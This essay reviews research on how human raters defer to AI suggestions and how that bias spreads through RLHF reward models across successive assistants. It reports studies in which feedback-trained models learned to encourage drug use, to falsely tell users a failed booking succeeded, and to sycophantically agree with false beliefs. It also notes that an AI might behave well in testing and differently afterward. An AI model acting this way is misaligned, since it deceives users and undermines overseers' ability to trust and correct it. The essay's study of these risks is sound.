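A judge can be less accurate than an AI system on most questions and still know things that the system doesn't. Choosing which research to pursue may be one example. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Most models did little better than chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

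Each model's score has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points either way, so small differences between models mean little. More importantly, the benchmark defines the researchers' preferences as correct. It shows that researchers share preferences that the models don't reproduce, but not that the preferred proposals would lead to better research. A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* also objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough information to form a considered opinion.

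To collect the preferences, Baig and colleagues had four researchers score each set of proposals alone, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then revise their scores. Agreement was 53% before the discussions. Afterward, it was 68% among judgments that researchers held with strong confidence. They measured agreement between people in different pairs, so it didn't rise just because partners had persuaded each other. Part of the increase comes from dropping the less confident judgments, which were probably harder. But the discussions also exposed simple mistakes, such as misreading a proposal, that a little more thought could fix.

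*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) reports a similar gap. AI judges agreed less with a human panel's ranking of research proposals than individual human reviewers did, and they differed more from people on novelty and feasibility than on clarity. This paper, too, uses human agreement to define the right answer.

People's advantage over AI may not extend to research in general. In *TasteVal* (2026), the best AI model beat an expert baseline at designing experiments. The baseline was strong because it used the best human attempt at each task, and the 24 experts had relevant research experience and had spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand. People may therefore add less to designing experiments than to deciding which questions are worth asking, but the two benchmarks differ in too many ways to establish that.

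### Selected, trained and paid judges

Developers can choose their judges, train them and pay them well, so results from ordinary users may exaggerate the problem. Some evidence supports this. The DeepMind raters became much more accurate with practice, and stronger programmers caught more silent errors. Developers can also give judges feedback. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people clearly took account of an AI advisor's record only when they learned the correct answers.

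Pay and effort aren't enough to make people good judges of AI output. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers were paid, had already completed a short version of the task and researched every question, yet they did no better than the deference baseline. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, payment and feedback made people reject more wrong answers but did not reduce the loss of accuracy caused by a faulty chatbot. Expertise probably matters more, because an expert can recognize a bad argument that a diligent beginner would accept. But experts are scarce, and scalable oversight is meant for work that even they can't easily check.

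Developers could measure how often their judges defer by mixing answers they know to be wrong into the normal workload. This would quickly identify a judge who caught 14% of those errors, even if 86% of their labels were correct. But the test can only use mistakes that someone has already recognized, and judges may do worse on mistakes that nobody has noticed.

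## What the findings mean for training AI on human preferences

In preference learning, raters often make judgments that can't be checked against a correct answer, such as which of two replies to a grieving person is kinder. If a rater picks a reply because an AI system favored it, the choice partly reflects what the system favors, not only what people want.

### From choices to values

Developers usually interpret these picks with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from statistics. It supposes that each response has some value to the person, and that the chance of choosing A over B depends on the difference:

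chance of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(value of A − value of B))

If the values are equal, the chance is 50%. A difference of 1 makes it 73%, and a difference of 2 makes it 88%. Running the formula backward turns choices into values:

value of A − value of B = ln(share of choices for A ÷ share of choices for B)

Developers call the model they fit to these choices a reward model, and the training that uses it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

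The formula allows for mistakes, since someone who prefers A will sometimes pick B, but it treats them as random noise around values that exist independently of the AI. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects that people's errors are often systematic, and that people construct many preferences from their reasons and values instead of recalling existing preferences. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) adds that developers wrongly treat preference data as independent of the AI systems people have been using.

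### What deference does to the estimate

Suppose that a rater who thought it over would choose A 30% of the time. Half the time, though, the rater adopts the view of an AI assistant, which always favors A:

observed share for A = 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 30% = 65%

value difference from considered choices = ln(0.30 ÷ 0.70) ≈ −0.85

value difference from observed choices = ln(0.65 ÷ 0.35) ≈ +0.62

The developer concludes that the rater prefers A, but on reflection the rater prefers B. Deferring on 29% of comparisons would be enough to bring the observed share of choices for B to 50% and hide that preference completely.

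Collecting more comparisons of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but doesn't move it from 65%. The margin of error is about 9 percentage points with 100 comparisons and about 1 point with 10,000. A developer who knew how often the rater deferred could work back to the rater's own preference for A, 30%. But the choices alone don't show how often the rater deferred, because a rater who really prefers A 65% of the time would produce the same data.

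Whether raters' deference to the assistant does harm depends on why the developer asked for their ratings. If the developer wants to know which answer is more accurate, and the assistant knows more than the rater, deferring may improve the label. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles for raters: extending the designers' own judgment, providing independent evidence about some fact, and deciding with authority as representatives of the public. In the first role, deferring does little damage if the assistant already shares the designers' judgment. In the second, raters who repeat the assistant add little evidence. In the third, deferring hands the raters' authority to the assistant, even when it chooses well.

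### How the error can carry over to the next assistant

Training can turn a modest error in the reward into a large change in behavior. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard idealized formula for this step. With only two kinds of response, it becomes:

new odds of A = old odds of A × e^(training strength × reward difference)

Suppose the assistant initially produces A half the time and the training strength is 3. Training on the mistaken difference of +0.62 raises that share to about 87%, while training on the considered difference of −0.85 would lower it to about 7%.

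The next raters may then consult the new assistant. Suppose they still defer half the time, and each new assistant always recommends whichever response won more often in the last round. If the current assistant recommends A in more than 70% of comparisons, A wins and every later assistant recommends A. If it recommends A less often, B wins and the raters have corrected the assistant. Raters who deferred on fewer than 29% of comparisons would correct even an assistant that always recommended A.

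In this example, the share of choices for A settles at 65%. It would rise further only if raters deferred more often or their considered views moved toward A. Both could happen, since people who start out using AI go on to use it more, and conversations with AI can change beliefs.

Qiu and colleagues' formal model has a similar tipping point. In it, people combine their own observations with an AI's view, while the AI learns from everyone's views. People take the AI's view as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it, so they count the same evidence twice. The group becomes certain of a false answer if:

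number of people × AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI > 1

With 100 people, trust levels just above 0.1 are enough, where 1 means giving the other's view the same weight as one's own. But Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each individual's view less weight as a group grows, and that fact-checking and sources of AI ability that don't depend on people could counteract the loop.

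Their evidence that the loop occurs outside the equations is mixed. In simulations, 100 copies of a language model consulted an "authority" that summarized their opinions, and their views converged. In real conversations with GPT models, the variety of ideas in users' messages fell suddenly after some new versions came out, but in other cases it increased. Changes in who used the models, or what they used them for, could also have caused these shifts.

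### Models trained on feedback

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, it learned to encourage drug use in users who wanted encouragement. It also learned to tell users that a failed flight booking had succeeded. Even when only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and treated everyone else normally.

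Obvious remedies worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety training barely reduced the harmful encouragement, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another AI model to filter out bad conversations stopped the trained model from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

This shows that training on flawed ratings can produce manipulation, but not how often real users would give such ratings. The booking case also isn't a failure of deliberation, because the simulated user couldn't see the error message and so couldn't have exposed the lie by thinking carefully about the reply. An experiment by Wen and colleagues, which Williams and colleagues cite, is better evidence that the problem extends beyond simulations. In that experiment, training on human ratings led models to mislead real people about factual and coding answers.

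Shapira and colleagues examined reward models that developers had already released. They took many factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and for each one generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the reward models scored the agreeing responses higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring response from a larger set made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

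They also prove, for an idealized case with unlimited data, that the reward favors agreement on average when the average log-odds of raters' choices favor it. Agreement can therefore win most comparisons without being favored by the reward. If raters favor the agreeing response 60% of the time in each of nine comparisons, but only 1% of the time in a tenth, the average log-odds are slightly against agreement because the single strong rejection outweighs the nine weak preferences.

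None of this shows that raters deferred to an AI, since they may have found agreement kinder or shared the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, a practice that *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes as common. In real use, people also gave above-average ratings to the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged as potentially disempowering, but those ratings don't show why people liked them.

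### Raters who see AI suggestions

Experiments on text labeling test deference more directly. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 people to label themes in community conversations, such as reasons for getting vaccinated. Five people labeled each excerpt. The overlap between the majority's labels and GPT-4's was 40% without AI suggestions and 81 to 87% when people saw GPT-4's suggestions.

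GPT-4's suggestions changed what the data seemed to show about the community. One theme, basing decisions on data, appeared in four of 200 excerpts without suggestions and in 19 with them. People became more confident with the suggestions but worked no faster. They took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. Their answers clearly moved toward the AI's, but it is hard to say whether they became less accurate, because people working without suggestions often disagreed with one another.

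Financial incentives may not solve this problem. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected AI-supplied labels. Those with a more favorable view of AI left more errors uncorrected, and paying the best performers extra made no meaningful difference.

Raters can also consult an AI on their own. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites an estimate that 30 to 40% of crowdworkers use language models to produce text, and a survey in which 34% of participants on the research platform Prolific admitted using them for open-ended questions. Fewer raters may seek help when picking one of two responses, since that takes less effort than writing. But even if a developer doesn't show raters an AI's view, it can't assume they haven't seen one.

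### Has anyone measured how much raters think?

Developers rarely collect even basic evidence of how much people deliberated. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes that standard preference datasets don't record how long people took to choose. These times would be hard to interpret anyway, because a quick choice may reflect a strong preference rather than a lack of thought. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a model of decision-making in which people choose quickly when one option is clearly better and slowly when the two are nearly tied.

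*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters notice when someone swaps their choices. Fifty people picked the better of two AI responses and then explained why. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected, labeled as their choice. They failed to report 91% of the swaps, and many praised features of the response they had rejected.

The missed swaps suggest that many of the preferences were weak, or that people remembered little of what they had read. They don't show that people chose without thinking, because the swap came after the choice, when people could no longer compare the responses side by side. Ordinary preference datasets record the original choice, so a missed swap would not corrupt them.

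Other researchers have tested whether raters are consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same response 68% of the time. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from existing data, which reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. Removing raters also changes whose views count, so the new verdicts aren't necessarily better.

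The idea that deference in preference data gradually shifts AI systems away from what people want is still an inference, though its individual steps have some support. None of these studies, and apparently no other published study, randomly assigned preference raters to see an AI's view and measured how much less they deliberated. Nor has anyone followed real raters and successive assistants through the full cycle of rating and training.

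Standard checks might not reveal such a shift. When Wu randomly reversed 10% of the labels used to train a small reward model, the model's accuracy at predicting people's choices fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Deference could be even harder to detect, because the choices that developers set aside for testing would contain the same bias. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, the average score of the same GPT-4 labels on a common accuracy measure rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the reference labels came from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

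### Asking before the AI answers

Developers could ask raters to choose before seeing the AI's view, then show it to them and let them revise. In the earlier example, raters would favor A 30% of the time at first and 65% after revising, so the AI's influence would at least be visible. Withholding the AI's view from a random half of raters would also reveal that influence, without asking anyone to choose twice. This seems the most practical response because it doesn't require a theory of what people truly want.

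Withholding AI assistance from raters can't remove opinions they formed in earlier conversations with AI, or stop them from opening a chatbot in another window. It also takes away help they may need. Developers could instead show raters evidence without a verdict, as in the DeepMind experiment where selected quotes made raters more accurate.

Another option is to encourage more considered judgments. Wu suggests having raters state their criteria before choosing. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating questions, rewording them and changing the order of the options, then giving less weight to answers that change. This would catch raters who answer at random, but not those who always copy the same assistant, because their answers could be perfectly consistent.

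Discussion can expose simple mistakes, as it did when AI safety researchers compared their scores in the TASTE study. But people may also agree because they follow the most confident person. To test which is happening, researchers could have one group discuss a set of comparisons while another thinks alone for the same time, then ask both groups weeks later to choose again and explain why. More effort doesn't always improve judgment. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people took a median of 1.92 minutes to compare two outputs directly and 4.73 minutes to score them against detailed criteria, yet the direct comparisons identified the better output more reliably.

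### Preferences that change under influence

Collecting better data doesn't settle which preferences an AI should satisfy once it has changed them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) represents a person as having different values in different states of mind. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first showing at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he rates each later showing at +100. The total is positive from the third showing onward, so an AI that maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at the time learns to convert him.

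Using only Bob's initial values avoids this if he starts as a skeptic, but if he starts as a believer, the AI will act to keep him one, even if he later has doubts. Retraining on his new preferences may not help, because if the AI has kept Bob a believer, he will still want conspiracy theories.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals for the AI and find problems with all of them. The most cautious goal allows the AI to act only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as inaction. This stops the AI from converting Bob, but in examples like his it also stops the AI from doing anything at all. Some of the other goals require knowing how a person's values would have developed without the AI, which, like crowding out, nobody can observe directly.

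The examples are deliberately simple, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people help friends whose values change, even without a complete theory of how to do it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) also models preferences and AI systems that change together, whereas earlier work on repeated retraining treated people's preferences as fixed from outside the system.

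Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower correction, penalizing agreement with a user's false belief just enough that training doesn't make such agreement more common. In the earlier example, a similar penalty on A would return its share to 50%, the level before training, whereas considered preferences would produce 7%. The method also requires a reliable way to detect agreement and to know which beliefs are false, so it offers little help with questions about values.

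### Norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think AI systems should follow standards suited to their role and negotiated by the people affected. For example, a good assistant would help someone facing a hard personal choice understand the options, without pretending to know which is best. Such a standard could rule out manipulative replies even if users rated them highly.

But someone still has to judge whether a reply meets the standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this and argue that developers already do something similar when they ask raters which response is more helpful or less harmful. They see the ratings as data about a standard rather than as the goal. Raters can still defer to an AI on whether a reply respects someone's autonomy as easily as on whether it is good, and the people negotiating the standards may consult AI too. The main advantage of a written standard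 is that outsiders can check the ratings against it.

### Could AI predict what people would say?

If human judgments are inconsistent and easy to influence, an AI might do better by predicting what people would want. Sophie Bridgers, one of the researchers behind the DeepMind fact-checking experiments, has debated this with a critic. Both accept that information about human values comes from people, but they disagree about how to use it.

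Bridgers and her colleagues want to improve the judgments themselves by having people from varied backgrounds deliberate, with help from AI to counter bias. An AI could question carefully chosen people, draft a set of principles from their answers, and show how the principles would apply in particular cases. The people would criticize the draft, and the AI could point out where their criticisms contradicted their earlier answers.

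The critic doubts that there is a single accurate judgment for this process to find. People's conclusions depend on what they happen to have read and how someone framed the arguments, and some snap judgments may be part of what they value. The critic would prefer an AI to learn a conception of human values that allows for inconsistency and disagreement. If the AI could accurately predict what a committee would decide, the committee wouldn't need to meet, and a real committee might even be easier to manipulate than a predicted one.

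Bridgers replies that people would still have to check whether the predictions were right, because their values may change and an AI might behave well during testing and differently afterward. She accepts that people could give less input once an AI had proved accurate, but thinks they would need to keep monitoring it.

The deference example supports her point about checking. An AI trained on the observed choices could correctly predict that raters will choose A 65% of the time and still be wrong about what they would choose on reflection. Finding the error would require new judgments from people who had not seen the AI's view. The critic's objection still applies to those judgments, because someone has to decide how much reflection is enough and what people should read before judging.

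Whether predictions could replace human raters may also depend on the raters' role. Sufficiently accurate predictions of their judgments could replace most of their work if they only provide evidence, but not if they have the authority to decide, just as a perfect opinion poll would not make an election unnecessary.
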